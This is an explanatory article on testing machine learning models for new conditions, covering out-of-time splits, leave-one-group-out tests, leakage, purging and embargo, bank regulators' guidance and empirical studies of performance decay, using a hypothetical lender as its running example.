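# Out-of-Time Testing, Group Analysis and Uncertainty Estimates: Evaluating Machine Learning on New Conditions

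## What a held-out test assumes and how new conditions break the assumption

Data scientists use out-of-time testing, group analysis and uncertainty estimates to estimate, before release, how well a machine learning model will do in conditions that its training data do not contain. The model learns from examples. A lender, for instance, collects past loans, each with the facts known on the day the borrower applied and a label recording whether the borrower later defaulted. A fitting procedure then adjusts the model until its forecasts match the labels as closely as possible. Out-of-time testing means testing the model on cases dated after everything in the training data. Group analysis means measuring its errors separately for each region, hospital or type of task, or withholding one whole group from training and testing on that group. Uncertainty estimates are the probabilities or ranges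 that a model attaches to its forecasts. Data scientists check these against what happened. For example, about one in five of the loans given a 20% chance of default should have defaulted.

All three methods build on the older practice of testing on a random sample of held-out data. Hardt (2025) writes in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* that machine learning "turns on one simple trick", meaning this way of splitting the data. Understanding why it works also shows where it fails.

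### Training, validation and test sets

A hypothetical lender made 60,000 loans in 12 regions from 2019 to 2024. It checks whether each loan has defaulted 12 months after issue, so its last labels arrived at the end of 2025. For a random split, the lender shuffles the loans, ignoring date and region, and assigns 40,000 to training, 10,000 to validation and 10,000 to the test. Real datasets of this kind can be much larger. *Modeling and Controlling Deployment Reliability under Temporal Distribution Shift* (2026) uses 1,347,681 loans from June 2007 to December 2018, of which 19.98% ended in default.

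Union College's *Train, validate and test partitions for out-of-time performance take planning and thought* describes the usual routine, in which researchers fit hundreds of candidate models to the training data, keep the one that does best on the validation data, and then measure it on the test data. They can't use the training data for that last step, because fitting has already adapted the model to chance features of those particular loans. Training error is therefore too optimistic, as Raschka notes in *Model Evaluation 2*, while test error is an unbiased estimate as long as the model and the test sample are chosen independently. The usual statistical guarantees fail on training data for the same reason, according to *Testing for Overfitting* (2023). Validation scores are also too optimistic, though less so, because the best of several hundred scores is partly due to luck.

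*Validation beyond the random split*, a chapter of the Stanford MS&E 125 course book, therefore advises using the test set once, after locking every decision. Breaking that rule seems to do less harm than one might fear. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* covers more than a hundred Kaggle competitions in which entrants scored themselves repeatedly against one held-out set, and a second, untouched set decided the final ranking. It compared the two rankings and found little evidence of substantial overfitting. This result is reassuring about reusing a test set, but it has no bearing on how a model performs on cases from a different source.

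### What the average error estimates

Suppose that a distribution P produces the cases, each a pair of features x (income, debts, region) and a label y. Let the loss ℓ be 1 for a wrong forecast and 0 for a right one. The risk of a model f is its expected loss under P:

R(f) = E[ℓ(f(x), y)], with (x, y) drawn from P.

Nobody can compute R(f), because nobody knows the full distribution P. As Dive into Deep Learning's *Environment and Distribution Shift* explains, practitioners use the average loss over a finite sample instead. The average over the test loans is an unbiased estimate of R(f) because the lender fixed f before looking at them. Each test loan therefore has expected loss R(f), and so does the average over all 10,000.

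The standard error measures how far the test error typically falls from the true error R(f). The model gets each test loan wrong with probability p = R(f), so the error on a single loan, counted as 1 if wrong and 0 if right, has variance p(1 − p). The average over n independent loans has variance p(1 − p)/n, so its standard error is √(p(1 − p)/n). If the lender's model gets 8% of the 10,000 test loans wrong, the standard error is √(0.08 × 0.92/10,000), or about 0.27 percentage points. The usual 95% margin is about twice that, so the lender can report an error of 8%, give or take 0.5 points.

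This result depends on two assumptions. The first is exchangeability, which means that shuffling the order of the cases leaves their joint probability unchanged, so a test case is typical of a future one. Exchangeability is enough to make the estimate unbiased, but the standard error also requires the cases to be independent. If one employer's closure causes 200 borrowers to default, the model's errors on them rise together and the formula understates the margin of error.

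The shuffle makes the test loans exchangeable with the training loans, because chance alone decided which set each loan went into. It doesn't make the loans of 2026 exchangeable with the training loans. The 8% is an estimate for one more loan from the same mix of years and regions, but the lender's new loans will all come from later years. A bigger test set doesn't help, because the margin covers only sampling error. With 1,000,000 test loans the margin would shrink to about 0.05 points, but if changing conditions move the error rate by 2 points from one year to the next, they would still do so.

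According to lecture slides from ML Foundations, a classifier should "at least" perform similarly on new data from the same source. A random split tests roughly that, but it also reproduces in the test set any fault in how people collected the data. Dive into Deep Learning describes a startup that was developing a blood test for a disease that mainly affects older men. Healthy older men were hard to recruit, so the company took its healthy samples from university students. A classifier could have separated the sick from the healthy with near-perfect accuracy because the two groups differed in age, hormone levels and much else unrelated to the disease. A random split would have put students in both the training and test sets, so the test would have confirmed that accuracy.

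Lenders learn outcomes only for the applicants they approve, yet they use the model to judge everyone who applies. *Managing dataset shift by adversarial validation for credit scoring* (Qian, Wang and colleagues, 2021) classes this as sample selection bias. Using the model can also change the data. Stanford MS&E 125 lists "predictions don't affect outcomes" among the assumptions behind ordinary validation, and Dive into Deep Learning gives a simplified example of breaking it. If a lender finds that applicants in Oxford shoes repay their loans and starts approving applicants on that basis, all applicants will soon wear Oxfords without becoming more creditworthy.

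### Three types of distribution shift

Distribution shift is any difference between P, the distribution that produced the training data, and Q, the distribution that produces the cases met in use. The joint probability of features x and label y factors as P(x)P(y | x) or as P(y)P(x | y), and the standard types of shift differ in which factor changes.

In covariate shift, the distribution of the features changes but the relationship P(y | x) stays the same. For example, the lender starts advertising to students and the share of applicants under 25 doubles, but a 23-year-old with a given income and debts defaults as often as before. Qian and colleagues give rising wages as another example, but this is covariate shift only if borrowers on a given salary are as likely to default as before. If prices rise along with wages, the same salary buys less, and P(y | x) changes too.

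In label shift, also called prior probability shift, the overall share of defaults P(y) changes while P(x | y) does not. More borrowers default, for example, but defaulters look like last year's defaulters. By Bayes' rule, every loan's odds of default are multiplied by the same factor, so the probabilities change but the ranking of loans from safest to riskiest stays the same. Shoeibi, Shabanpour and colleagues (2026), in *A Decision-Support Audit Protocol for Supervision Drift in Proxy-Labeled Credit-Risk Prediction*, trained models on 2013 loans from the US platform LendingClub and tested them on 2016 loans. The share of defaults rose from 15.6% to 23.3% between the two years. Under pure label shift, that rise would multiply the odds by about 1.64, so a loan with a 20% probability of default based on the 2013 data would have a 29% probability in 2016.

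Shoeibi and colleagues found a pattern much like this. The models ranked loans about as well in 2016 as in 2013, with an AUC (the chance that a model ranks a random defaulter as riskier than a random repayer) between 0.61 and 0.66 in both years. The stated probabilities had drifted, and applying the same correction to every loan's odds removed 64 to 93% of the average gap between stated and observed default rates. Shoeibi and colleagues still rightly decline to name a cause. The public file leaves out loans that had not yet reached a final status, and it gives neither the length of each loan nor the date of the last check, so the rise in defaults could reflect riskier borrowers or merely which loans had finished. Label shift is the natural assumption where the label causes the features, as a disease causes symptoms. In lending the causation mostly runs the other way, which is a theoretical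 reason for caution, and Qian and colleagues expect covariate shift and concept shift there.

Concept shift is a change in P(y | x) itself. For example, the lender raises its interest rate, monthly payments go up, and borrowers with the same income, debts and history as before default more often. *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) calls this the hardest type of shift, since no method can be robust to arbitrary changes in the relationship between features and labels. According to *LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular Y|X-Shifts* (2024), covariate shift prevails in image recognition, where people label different pictures consistently, while changes in P(y | x) prevail in tabular data like the lender's because of missing variables and hidden confounders. The type of shift therefore depends partly on which variables the lender records. A rise in the interest rate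 is a change in x if the rate is recorded as a column, and appears as a change in P(y | x) if it isn't.

The types of shift also differ in when the lender can detect them. Qian and colleagues use a technique called adversarial validation, which trains a second classifier to tell old loans from new ones by their features alone. An AUC near 0.5 means the classifier can't tell them apart, and an AUC near 1 means the two sets differ sharply. The lender can run this check on the day the applications arrive, but it can't detect concept shift, because it doesn't use labels, and the labels of new loans are 12 months away. Dive into Deep Learning gives an extreme example in which every cat becomes a dog and every dog a cat while the pictures stay the same. Nobody could detect that change from the pictures alone.

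Even the milder types of shift can be hard to tell apart. *Invariance assumptions for class distribution estimation* (2023) notes that, under the paper's assumptions, data alone cannot separate label shift from covariate shift. Separating them requires outside knowledge about how the old and new distributions relate. Without any assumption about that relationship, learning a robust classifier is impossible, according to *Dive into Deep Learning*.

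### New mixtures and cases outside the data

The type of shift matters less for what a lender can do in advance than whether the new cases are old kinds of cases in new proportions. Suppose that 80% of the test loans went to salaried borrowers, for whom the model is wrong 6% of the time, and 20% to the self-employed, for whom it is wrong 16% of the time. The average error is again 8%. If next year's applicants are split evenly between the two groups, and each group otherwise stays the same, the lender can calculate the new error without any new labels, as 0.5 × 6% + 0.5 × 16% = 11%.

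This is an example of importance weighting, which estimates risk under Q from data drawn from P by multiplying each case's loss by Q(x)/P(x). Here, each salaried borrower gets a weight of 0.625 and each self-employed borrower gets 2.5. The estimate becomes less precise because it depends more on the 2,000 self-employed loans, and the margin of error widens from 0.5 to about 0.8 points. If Q produces cases that P never does, P(x) is zero and the weight is infinite, so reweighting past loans can't estimate the risk of a kind of loan that was never made.

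Stanford's MS&E 125 course gives an example of a model failing outside the range of its training data. Mono County in California usually has clean air, but dust storms and wildfires have pushed its daily air quality index above 8,000. A linear model that used the previous day's reading, fitted only to days below 300, predicted 30 for a day when the index was 7,835. On ordinary days the previous day's reading is mostly noise, so the fit gave it a weight of almost exactly zero, which left the model unable to respond when that reading was extreme.

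The same problem arises in lending. Tan (2026), in *Learned Monotone Recurrent Features in Governed Credit Scoring*, used records from Fannie Mae, a US mortgage finance company, to train models on mortgages made through 2005 and test them on mortgages from 2007 to 2009. In the training period, unemployment ran between 4.4 and 5.6% and house prices rose. In the test period, unemployment reached 10%, and at the worst point house prices were falling 13% a year. Adding unemployment and house prices to the model as eight ordinary input columns raised AUC by 0.0167 on held-out loans from the same mix as the training loans, but lowered it by 0.0020 on the 2007 to 2009 loans.

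The loss is tiny, but a lender relying on the first test would have adopted the inputs with confidence. Tan attributes the loss to the model's decision trees, which split each input at thresholds learned in the boom. A tree trained only on unemployment rates up to 5.6% has no threshold above that, so it treats 10% the same as 5.6%. Yet when Tan built the same two series into the way the model summarises each borrower's payment history, AUC on the crisis loans rose by 0.015 to 0.021. A model can therefore still do well on cases outside the range of its training data, but this depends on its form, and data from inside the range give little warning of whether it will.

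### Four kinds of novelty

Practitioners usually know what will change, such as the year or the branch of the firm, but not which type of shift it will cause. Lecture notes from the University of Pennsylvania list changes over time, environment and subgroup separately from covariate, label and concept shift, and call them for the most part "an orthogonal property". A new year can bring any of these three types of shift, or all of them at once. The kinds of novelty below are ordered roughly from least to most new.

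| Kind of novelty | For the lender | Test that imitates it |
|---|---|---|
| Later cases of the same kind | Loans made in 2026 on the same terms in the same 12 regions | Out-of-time test |
| A new group | The first loans in a 13th region | Leave-one-group-out test |
| A new operating condition | A recession, or a legal cap on interest rates | Either test, if past data contain a comparable change to withhold |
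| A new task | Forecasting how much money a defaulter will eventually repay | Neither, unless the data cover many tasks |

For the out-of-time test, the lender might train on loans from 2019 to 2022 and test on loans from 2024, which also removes the leakage from using later loans to forecast earlier ones. For the leave-one-group-out test, it trains on 11 regions, tests on the twelfth, and repeats this until it has tested on every region. Group analysis also includes measuring errors separately for each subgroup, such as salaried and self-employed borrowers, which handles new mixtures of known cases.

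A new operating condition is harder to imitate in a test because it can affect every region at once, leaving no unaffected group for comparison, and because data from calm years contain no examples of it. Among the Fannie Mae mortgages that Tan studied, the default rate over a 24-month window was 1.3% for loans made in 2004, 9.8% for those made in 2007 and 0.4% by 2010. An out-of-time test with 2004 as its final year would have measured how well a model handled later cases, but not how well it would handle a crisis. A new task is a larger change still, because the label means something different and the old error rate is no longer the right quantity to measure. This order is only rough, since a model may well do better in a quiet year in a 13th region than in a crash in the 12 regions it was trained on.

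Uncertainty estimates have no row in the table because they create no new test condition. They estimate how uncertain a model's prediction is for a particular case, which is useful if the uncertainty rises when the case is unusual. The lender can check whether it rises in a 13th region only on held-out loans that resemble a 13th region, and getting those requires out-of-time testing or group analysis. The lender can't assume that it will rise. The prediction intervals in the Stanford chapter come from the model's past errors, and they widen for ordinary noise but not for conditions absent from the training data. Some methods offer formal guarantees for their intervals, but these depend on exchangeability, the same assumption that supports the random split.

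## How an out-of-time test is built

An out-of-time test splits the data by date instead of at random. The lender picks a day in the past, builds the model as if that day were today, and tests it against outcomes that arrived later. Most of the work goes into keeping later information out of the training data.

### The procedure for one date

Suppose the hypothetical lender issued its 60,000 loans at a steady 10,000 a year from 2019 to 2024, and each loan's label arrives 12 months after issue. One test could be built as follows.

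1. The lender fixes a decision date, here 1 January 2024.
2. It keeps only what it knew on that date. A loan issued on 31 December 2022 completed its 12 months on 31 December 2023, so the lender knows the outcome of every loan issued up to the end of 2022.
3. It trains the model on those 40,000 loans, and uses them alone for every choice about the model's design.
4. It leaves a gap by setting aside the 10,000 loans issued in 2023.
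5. It tests the model on the 10,000 loans issued in 2024. The last of their outcomes arrive at the end of 2025, when the lender can calculate the score.
6. It moves the decision date and repeats the steps.

The gap is easy to forget because by 2026 the lender's file also contains labels for the 2023 loans. But a loan issued in June 2023 got its label in June 2024, five months after the decision date. Suppose a factory closes in March 2024 and its workers stop paying. Their 2023 loans enter the file as defaults, and a model trained on them learns to rate applicants from that town as riskier. It then predicts well on the 2024 loans affected by the same closure, although nobody knew about the closure on 1 January 2024.

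By the decision date, the lender knew that some of the 2023 loans had already defaulted. Adding only those loans would bias the training data, because a loan can default early but can't count as good until its 12 months are up. Counting all the unfinished loans as good would bias the data the other way. To use more recent data, the lender can shorten the outcome to default within six months. Loans issued up to the end of June 2023 then qualify, but the model forecasts a slightly different outcome.

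The gap also has to cover delays in recording. If staff take 60 days to enter a default, the training data should end 60 days earlier. The test is still fair with this gap, since the lender faces the same delay in practice. On 1 January 2026, its newest loans with known outcomes date from the end of 2024. The lender would normally refit the model on all the data up to then before using it, so the test score measures its way of building models rather than the exact model it will release.

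### Moving the date forward

The lender can repeat the test with earlier decision dates, which data scientists call backtesting. Each time, it can train the model on all the earlier loans with known outcomes (an expanding window) or only on the most recent ones, here two years' worth (a sliding window).

| Decision date | Expanding window | Sliding window | Test loans | Score available |
|---|---|---|---|---|
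| 1 January 2021 | 2019 | Too little data | 2021 | End of 2022 |
| 1 January 2022 | 2019–2020 | 2019–2020 | 2022 | End of 2023 |
| 1 January 2023 | 2019–2021 | 2020–2021 | 2023 | End of 2024 |
| 1 January 2024 | 2019–2022 | 2021–2022 | 2024 | End of 2025 |

A sliding window helps if the relationship between features and default has changed, because it drops loans that reflect the old relationship. But it also leaves fewer loans to learn from, and it can drop the only bad year on record. The outcome for Tan's Fannie Mae mortgages is measured over 24 months, so a lender training on 1 January 2015 with a five-year window would have used loans from 2008 to 2012 and dropped the crisis-hit loans of 2007.

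The choice of window also affects how to read the results. With an expanding window, the model tested on 2024 loans has twice as much training data as the one tested on 2022 loans, so a better score could come from more data or an easier year. A sliding window keeps the amount of training data roughly constant. Running both takes little extra work and shows whether the older loans help.

A single cutoff takes less computing and may be the only option when the data covers a short period. But 10,000 loans from 2024 still cover only one year, and the margin of error doesn't account for how scores might differ in another year. Four tests give some idea of how much scores vary between years, but the results aren't independent, because with an expanding window all four models learn from the 2019 loans. Four neighbouring years may also contain no recession.

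### Scoring the test with AUC

Error rates are hard to compare across years because they can change with the share of loans that default. A model that predicts every loan will be repaid has an error rate equal to the default rate, so its error rate rises in a bad year even though it is no worse at telling good loans from bad. Many researchers therefore report AUC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the ranking measure from the previous section.

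To calculate it, the lender pairs every loan that defaulted with every loan that didn't. A pair scores 1 if the model gave the defaulted loan the higher risk, ½ if it gave both the same risk, and 0 otherwise. AUC is the average over all pairs. With m defaulted loans and n repaid ones,

AUC = (1/mn) × Σ (1 if s(defaulted) > s(repaid), ½ if equal, 0 if lower),

where s is the model's risk score and the sum runs over all mn pairs. Suppose two defaulted loans had scores of 0.30 and 0.12, and three repaid loans had scores of 0.20, 0.12 and 0.05. The loan at 0.30 outranks all three repaid loans and earns 3 points. The loan at 0.12 loses one comparison, ties one and wins one, for 1.5 points. The AUC is 4.5/6, or 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5 on average and a perfect ranking gives 1.

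AUC depends only on the order of the predicted probabilities, so halving all of them would leave it unchanged. A lender that uses the probabilities to set interest rates therefore also needs to check whether they are too high or too low.

### Purging and embargo

Skipping the 2023 loans is a simple case of purging, which means removing training cases whose outcome periods overlap with those of the test cases. In 2017, Marcos López de Prado developed a fuller version for financial data by modifying cross-validation. Cross-validation divides the data into blocks and tests on each block in turn after training on all the others, including blocks from later dates.

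Suppose the lender tests on the 2021 loans this way. Their outcomes are decided between January 2021 and December 2022. Loans from 2020 were still running in 2021, and loans from 2022 began while some of the test loans were still running. Purging removes both years from the training data, leaving 2019, 2023 and 2024. An embargo then removes a further stretch after the test block, in case the effects of events in that block linger. With 1,000 observations in date order, a 5% embargo drops the 50 that follow each test block. An ordinary forward test needs no embargo because no training case comes after the test block.

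A combinatorial version withholds several blocks at a time to get more results from the same history. Six blocks taken two at a time give 15 splits and test each block five times. This suits trading data, where an outcome may take days, much better than loans. If the lender withheld 2020 and 2023 from its six years of loans, every remaining year would be next to a withheld one, and purging would leave nothing to train on. The method also isn't strictly out-of-time testing. Even after purging, a model tested on 2021 loans could have been trained on loans from 2023 and 2024, which someone deciding in 2021 wouldn't have had. It can still help the lender choose between models when data are scarce.

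### Leakage within the dates

Splitting the rows by date isn't enough if they contain values recorded after that date. Databases often overwrite old entries, so a borrower's record may show an income that staff corrected six months after the loan began, or an unemployment rate that a statistics office has since revised. The model then trains on numbers that nobody had on the day of the application. An extreme case is a column for calls from the collections department, which is filled in only when a borrower stops paying. To prevent this, the lender needs to store each value with the date it became available, and use the version that existed on the day of the application.

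Imputation, which means filling in missing values, can leak in the same way. If a borrower reported an income in 2021 and another in 2024, a program that draws a straight line between them to fill in 2022 has used the 2024 figure. Other preprocessing can leak too. Models often work better when each column is rescaled to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, but calculating the mean income from all six years lets 2024 wages affect the training data. The lender should calculate such quantities from the training loans only and apply them unchanged to the test loans.

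Repeated tuning on the final period leaks information into the model through the builder's choices. Suppose the lender tries 200 equally good models on the 2024 loans, each with a true error of 8%, and keeps the one that scores best. If the scores varied independently, with the standard error of 0.27 points from the previous section, the best model would show an error of about 7.3% by luck alone. Real models make many of the same mistakes, so the bias is usually smaller. But the lender has also picked the model that best suited 2024, and that year's conditions may not return. The lender can avoid this by tuning on the earlier rounds of the backtest and leaving the 2024 loans until the end.

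### What bank regulators ask for

In the current texts of the US banking agencies and the European Central Bank (ECB), out-of-time testing is an option or an expectation, not a binding rule. The ECB comes closer to requiring it. In its guide to the internal models that banks use to calculate how much capital they must hold, the ECB (2026) expects banks to validate these models before first use and every year afterwards. For machine learning models, validators "should pay particular attention to" performance on out-of-sample and out-of-time data. The out-of-sample data should be independent of the data used to train the model or choose its settings.

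The ECB added these expectations to its guide in July 2025, in a new section on machine learning. According to *ECB streamlining supervisory guidance to improve clarity and transparency*, a summary by the law firm A&O Shearman, the changes of June 2026 were limited and removed expectations on a different subject, the credit conversion factor. The guide sets out how the ECB understands the underlying EU regulation, which is more general and requires banks to validate models regularly and test their outputs against outcomes.

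On 17 April 2026, US banking agencies replaced their 2011 guidance on model risk management. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) lists out-of-time testing among the activities that model testing "may include", so banks can choose whether to do it. The guidance sets no enforceable standards, and supervisors won't criticise a bank merely for departing from it, though they can still act against unsafe practices or breaches of law. The agencies expect it to matter most for banks with over $30 billion in assets, and it excludes generative and agentic AI. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, also withdrew its 1997 guidance on credit scoring. According to the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the agencies plan to ask for information on how banks use AI, including generative and agentic AI.

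### Separating dates and separating units

A cut by date puts each record on one side or the other, but a unit (the borrower, patient or machine that the records describe) can have records on both sides. In the single-author preprint *Auditing Identity and Timing Signals in Operational Logs*, Hendel (2026) measured how often this happens. With the cut at the 80th percentile of time, 95% of hard drives and 75% of mortgages had records on both sides. The mortgage data have one record per loan per month, and the drive data have one per drive per day. Our hypothetical lender has only one row per loan, so its overlap would come from borrowers who return for another loan.

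This matters if a model can recognise a unit and remember its label. Hendel built two audits to measure how much records reveal, and applied them to seven public datasets covering intensive care, hard drives, mortgages, ships, online students and wind turbines. The identity audit trains a classifier to tell whether two records came from the same unit, and pairs from different units are matched on time. The timing audit trains a classifier to tell which of two records from one unit came first. Both audits use only units with no recorded failure, default or other event, and test the classifier on units it wasn't trained on.

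If the records carry no such information, the expected AUC is exactly 0.5. Hendel's proof swaps the two items in every pair. Because nothing in the records distinguishes the items, the swap leaves the distribution of the data unchanged. But it also turns every win into a loss, so AUC becomes 1 − AUC. AUC and 1 − AUC must therefore have the same average, and that average must be 0.5.

The identity AUC was 1.000 for drives and mortgages, 0.955 for ships and 0.660 for students. Some of this could come from differences in type, such as between a tug and a tanker, so Hendel repeated the audit using only the most similar units for comparison. The AUC stayed at 0.923 or above for drives, mortgages and ships but fell to 0.542 for students, so the student records mostly revealed the type of student. The wind data had too few turbines for the identity audit. Time was harder to detect. The timing AUC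 for mortgages was 0.834, but it fell to 0.549 without the loan's balance, age and remaining term, which change on a schedule. For drives, ships, students and turbines, the timing AUC was below 0.6.

To find out whether recognition inflates test scores, Hendel trained pairs of models on equal amounts of data and tested them on the same records. Only one model in each pair was trained on other records from the test units. Under a calendar split, including those records raised AUC by about 0.04 for drives and by 0.04 to 0.06 for mortgages, depending on the features. With a long gap between training and test, which Hendel calls an embargo, the increase for mortgages with all features was 0.032, while the range for drives included zero.

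These increases probably overstate the problem for a carefully built out-of-time test. Hendel labelled every record of a drive that ever failed as a failure. A drive with records after the cut was still working on that date, so labelling its earlier records as failures used information from the future. The lender's procedure would exclude such labels for the same reason it excludes the 2023 loans.

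The intensive-care data show what sharing units can do to a choice between methods. Staff measure many of a patient's values only occasionally, and a common way to fill the hours in between is to carry the last measurement forward. This uses only past data, so it passes the time check for imputation. But it also repeats the same numbers hour after hour, which makes a patient easier to recognise. The identity AUC rose from 0.916 to 0.993. Hendel then trained models to forecast the onset of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, within 12 hours, with these AUCs:

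| Values used | Patient's hours split between training and test | Patients held out |
|---|---|---|
| Raw | 0.724 | 0.694 |
| Carried forward | 0.887 | 0.740 |
| Apparent gain | 0.163 | 0.046 |

Carrying values forward helps on new patients, but the shared-patient test exaggerates the gain more than threefold. It can also favour the wrong method. Carrying forward beat a regression-based fill by 0.079 with shared patients, but the two were level with patients held out. In a related experiment, the preprocessing leak described earlier (computing average fill values from all the data instead of only the training rows) changed the effect of sharing patients by at most 0.0002.

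Hendel found a similar exaggeration when predicting deaths in a second intensive-care dataset, where the gain was 0.150 with shared patients and 0.068 without. The two datasets share a source hospital, so this is only partly independent confirmation. A high identity AUC doesn't predict the size of the exaggeration. When Hendel trained only on a patient's earlier hours, and only on those whose 12-hour outcome was already known, sharing patients no longer raised the score. But all those earlier hours had negative labels, so the model had no record of approaching sepsis to memorise. Recognising a patient can therefore be harmless, but this result doesn't show that training only on earlier data always makes it so.

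Even when a model is tested on patients it wasn't trained on, a good score may depend little on their clinical values. A model given only the hour of the stay and how often staff had taken each measurement reached an AUC of 0.761, and adding the clinical values raised it to 0.779. Without the simpler model for comparison, a hospital might credit the blood tests with most of the performance.

Separating dates, even by a long gap, therefore doesn't replace separating units. In Hendel's data, drive records up to a month apart were hard to put in order (timing AUC 0.525) and those three to six months apart were easier (0.734), but the identity AUC was 1.000 at both distances.

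The controls the lender needs depend on how it will use the model. For first-time applicants, it should train on loans issued up to the end of 2022 and test on 2024 loans to people with no earlier loan in the training data. For returning borrowers, it can keep their earlier loans in training if it knew the outcomes by the decision date, because it will have those records when they apply again. A lender that serves both groups should report a separate score for each.

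## How much performance falls on later data

Models usually score lower on later data than on held-out data from their training years. In the comparisons below, the fall ranges from about 3 points to more than 18, though in some periods scores rise. Part of this variation comes from how researchers chose their datasets and dates, so the figures are hard to interpret without knowing how each study was designed.

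### Random splits compared with later data

Security researchers encountered this problem early because malware keeps changing. In *TESSERACT* (2019), Pendlebury and colleagues argued that published scores for Android malware detectors were often inflated, partly because researchers had ignored the order in which apps appeared when splitting them into training and test sets.

Random splits remained the norm elsewhere. *Evaluating Model Performance in Medical Datasets Over Time* (2023), which introduces the EMDOT testing package, surveys 63 papers from a conference on machine learning in health and the journal *Radiology*. Six contained no model. Of the other 57, one clearly split its data by time, and three didn't make their split clear.

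In *Wild-Time*, Yao, Choi and colleagues (2022) put together five datasets with six tasks. For each task, they trained a standard model on the earlier years, then compared its score on held-out cases from those years with its score on later years.

| Task | Measure | Training years | Later years | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sex of pupils in US yearbook portraits | Accuracy | 98.0 | 79.5 | 18.5 |
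| Land use in satellite images | Accuracy | 58.1 | 54.1 | 4.0 |
| Hospital readmission within 15 days | Accuracy | 73.0 | 61.3 | 11.7 |
| Death in hospital | AUC × 100 | 90.9 | 72.9 | 18.0 |
| Category of a news headline | Accuracy | 79.4 | 70.4 | 9.0 |
| Field of a research preprint, from its title | Accuracy | 53.8 | 45.9 | 7.8 |

The abstract gives an average drop of 20%, but these six falls average 11.5 points, or about 15% of the starting score. Neither figure estimates the fall on a typical dataset, because Yao and colleagues only accepted datasets on which performance dropped substantially. They trained models on both periods to check whether the later cases were simply harder, and attributed the falls to distribution shift. They also tried 13 training methods, including several designed to handle shift, and none was consistently more robust than ordinary training.

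In *TabReD*, Rubachev, Kartashev and colleagues (2024) examined 100 datasets commonly used to compare models on tabular data. After setting aside datasets with other faults, they judged that 53 might drift over time. Only 15 of those had the dates needed for an out-of-time test. The team therefore assembled eight dated datasets from industry, covering tasks such as predicting loan default and delivery times, and compared three splits by time with three random splits of the same size.

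Scores were generally lower on the later data, and the ranking of the models changed. XGBoost, a popular method based on decision trees, lost part of its lead over neural networks on six of the eight datasets. Rubachev and colleagues suggest that tree methods may be less robust to shift, or may benefit more from the leakage in a random split. The change in ranking is a bigger problem for a lender than a uniform fall, because if every model lost the same amount, you could still find the best one with a random split.

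Performance can also fall within days. In *Aeolus*, Xu, Yuan and colleagues (2025) predicted late arrivals among 287,845 US flights from 1 to 15 June 2024. They trained seven models on the earliest 60% of the data and tested them on the last 20%, then repeated this with a random split. Average AUC was 0.057 lower on the later flights (0.582) than under the random split (0.639). TabulaRNN, a recurrent neural network, ranked second under the random split and sixth on the later flights.

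Xu and colleagues attribute the difference to leakage. This is plausible because one storm can delay hundreds of flights, and a random split puts some of them in the training set and others in the test set. But the last 20% of the data covers only about three days, which may have been unusually hard to predict. The result also depends on the measure. Three of the seven models had higher accuracy on the later flights than under the random split, even though their AUC was lower.

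### Choosing a model and testing it

There are strong reasons to run the final test on later data. It also seems natural to choose the model the same way, training on the oldest loans and validating on the newest ones before the cutoff, as Rubachev and colleagues did.

Cai and Ye (2025), in *Understanding the Limits of Deep Tabular Methods with Temporal Shift*, changed only the validation step on the same eight datasets. They shuffled all the data from before the cutoff, then trained on one part and validated on the other, instead of validating on the newest part. Performance on the final test, which still used later data, improved by an average of 2.17% across 11 types of model.

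The first is training lag. Suppose the lender has labelled loans from 2019 to 2022 and will test on loans from 2024. If it sets aside all the 2022 loans for validation, the model learns nothing from the most recent labelled year. A random validation set takes a few loans from every year, so most of the 2022 loans stay in training. To isolate this effect, Cai and Ye kept the validation and test sets fixed and moved only the training data closer to the test period. Performance rose by an average of 1.62% across three models.

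The second is validation bias. The validation loans, from 2022, are one year newer than the last training loans, from 2021, but the test loans are three years newer. The lender therefore picks the model that does best one year ahead, when it needs one that does well three years ahead. To measure this bias, Cai and Ye kept the training and test sets fixed and changed the validation set so that it was about as far from the training data as the test set was. This improved performance by 0.59%.

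Random validation made the scores less stable, raising their standard deviation by 154% on average, though the increase ranged from almost nothing for some neural networks to 616% for LightGBM, another tree method. Cai and Ye got the same average gain, 2.18%, with only a 17% rise in standard deviation by training on the newest data and validating on the oldest. For the lender, that could mean training on 2020 to 2022 and validating on 2019. This works if conditions change about as much going three years back as going three years forward. When they tested this directly, validating on older data instead of newer data lowered performance by 0.91%, less than the 1.62% gained by removing the lag.

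Rubachev and colleagues found that retrieval models, which predict by looking up similar past cases, did poorly on their datasets. Cai and Ye attribute this partly to training lag, because a retrieval model can't look up recent cases that are missing from its training data. Removing the lag helped the retrieval model more than the other two models they tried. But in the wider comparison, a plain neural network gained 4.30% from random validation and the same retrieval model gained 2.53%, so lag isn't a problem only for retrieval models.

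None of this supports using a random sample for the final test. Cai and Ye had to test every model on later data to see that random validation chose better models. A lender can also avoid the lag by choosing the model's settings on the 2022 loans and then refitting it on all four years. This is harder with neural networks because training them often requires validation data to determine when to stop.

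### Testing every training period on every test period

Testing with a single cutoff can't separate the effect of old training data from the difficulty of the test year. In *Drift Happens*, Holzinger and Colletti (2026) trained a model at every possible cutoff and tested each one on every period. They arranged the scores in a matrix, where the entry Mᵢⱼ is the score on period j of a model trained on all periods up to i. They trained each model on 70% of the cases in each of its training periods and used the other 30% to test it on those periods.

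They then calculated an in-period score, which is the mean of the diagonal entries Mᵢᵢ; a future score, which is the mean of all entries with j > i; and decay, which is the in-period score minus the future score. A hypothetical matrix of AUCs for the lender shows how to read the results.

| Training loans | 2022 test loans | 2023 test loans | 2024 test loans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 2022 | 0.74 | 0.69 | 0.71 |
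| Up to 2023 | 0.74 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Up to 2024 | 0.74 | 0.72 | 0.74 |

Along the first row, the model's score falls by 0.05 in 2023 and partly rises again in 2024. 2023 was a harder year, since even a model that has learned from 2023 loans scores only 0.72 on it. Within each column, the old model is 0.03 behind an up-to-date one, so its higher score in 2024 reflects an easier year and not a recovery. Decay compares scores along the rows, so it mixes the effect of the model's age with the difficulty of each year.

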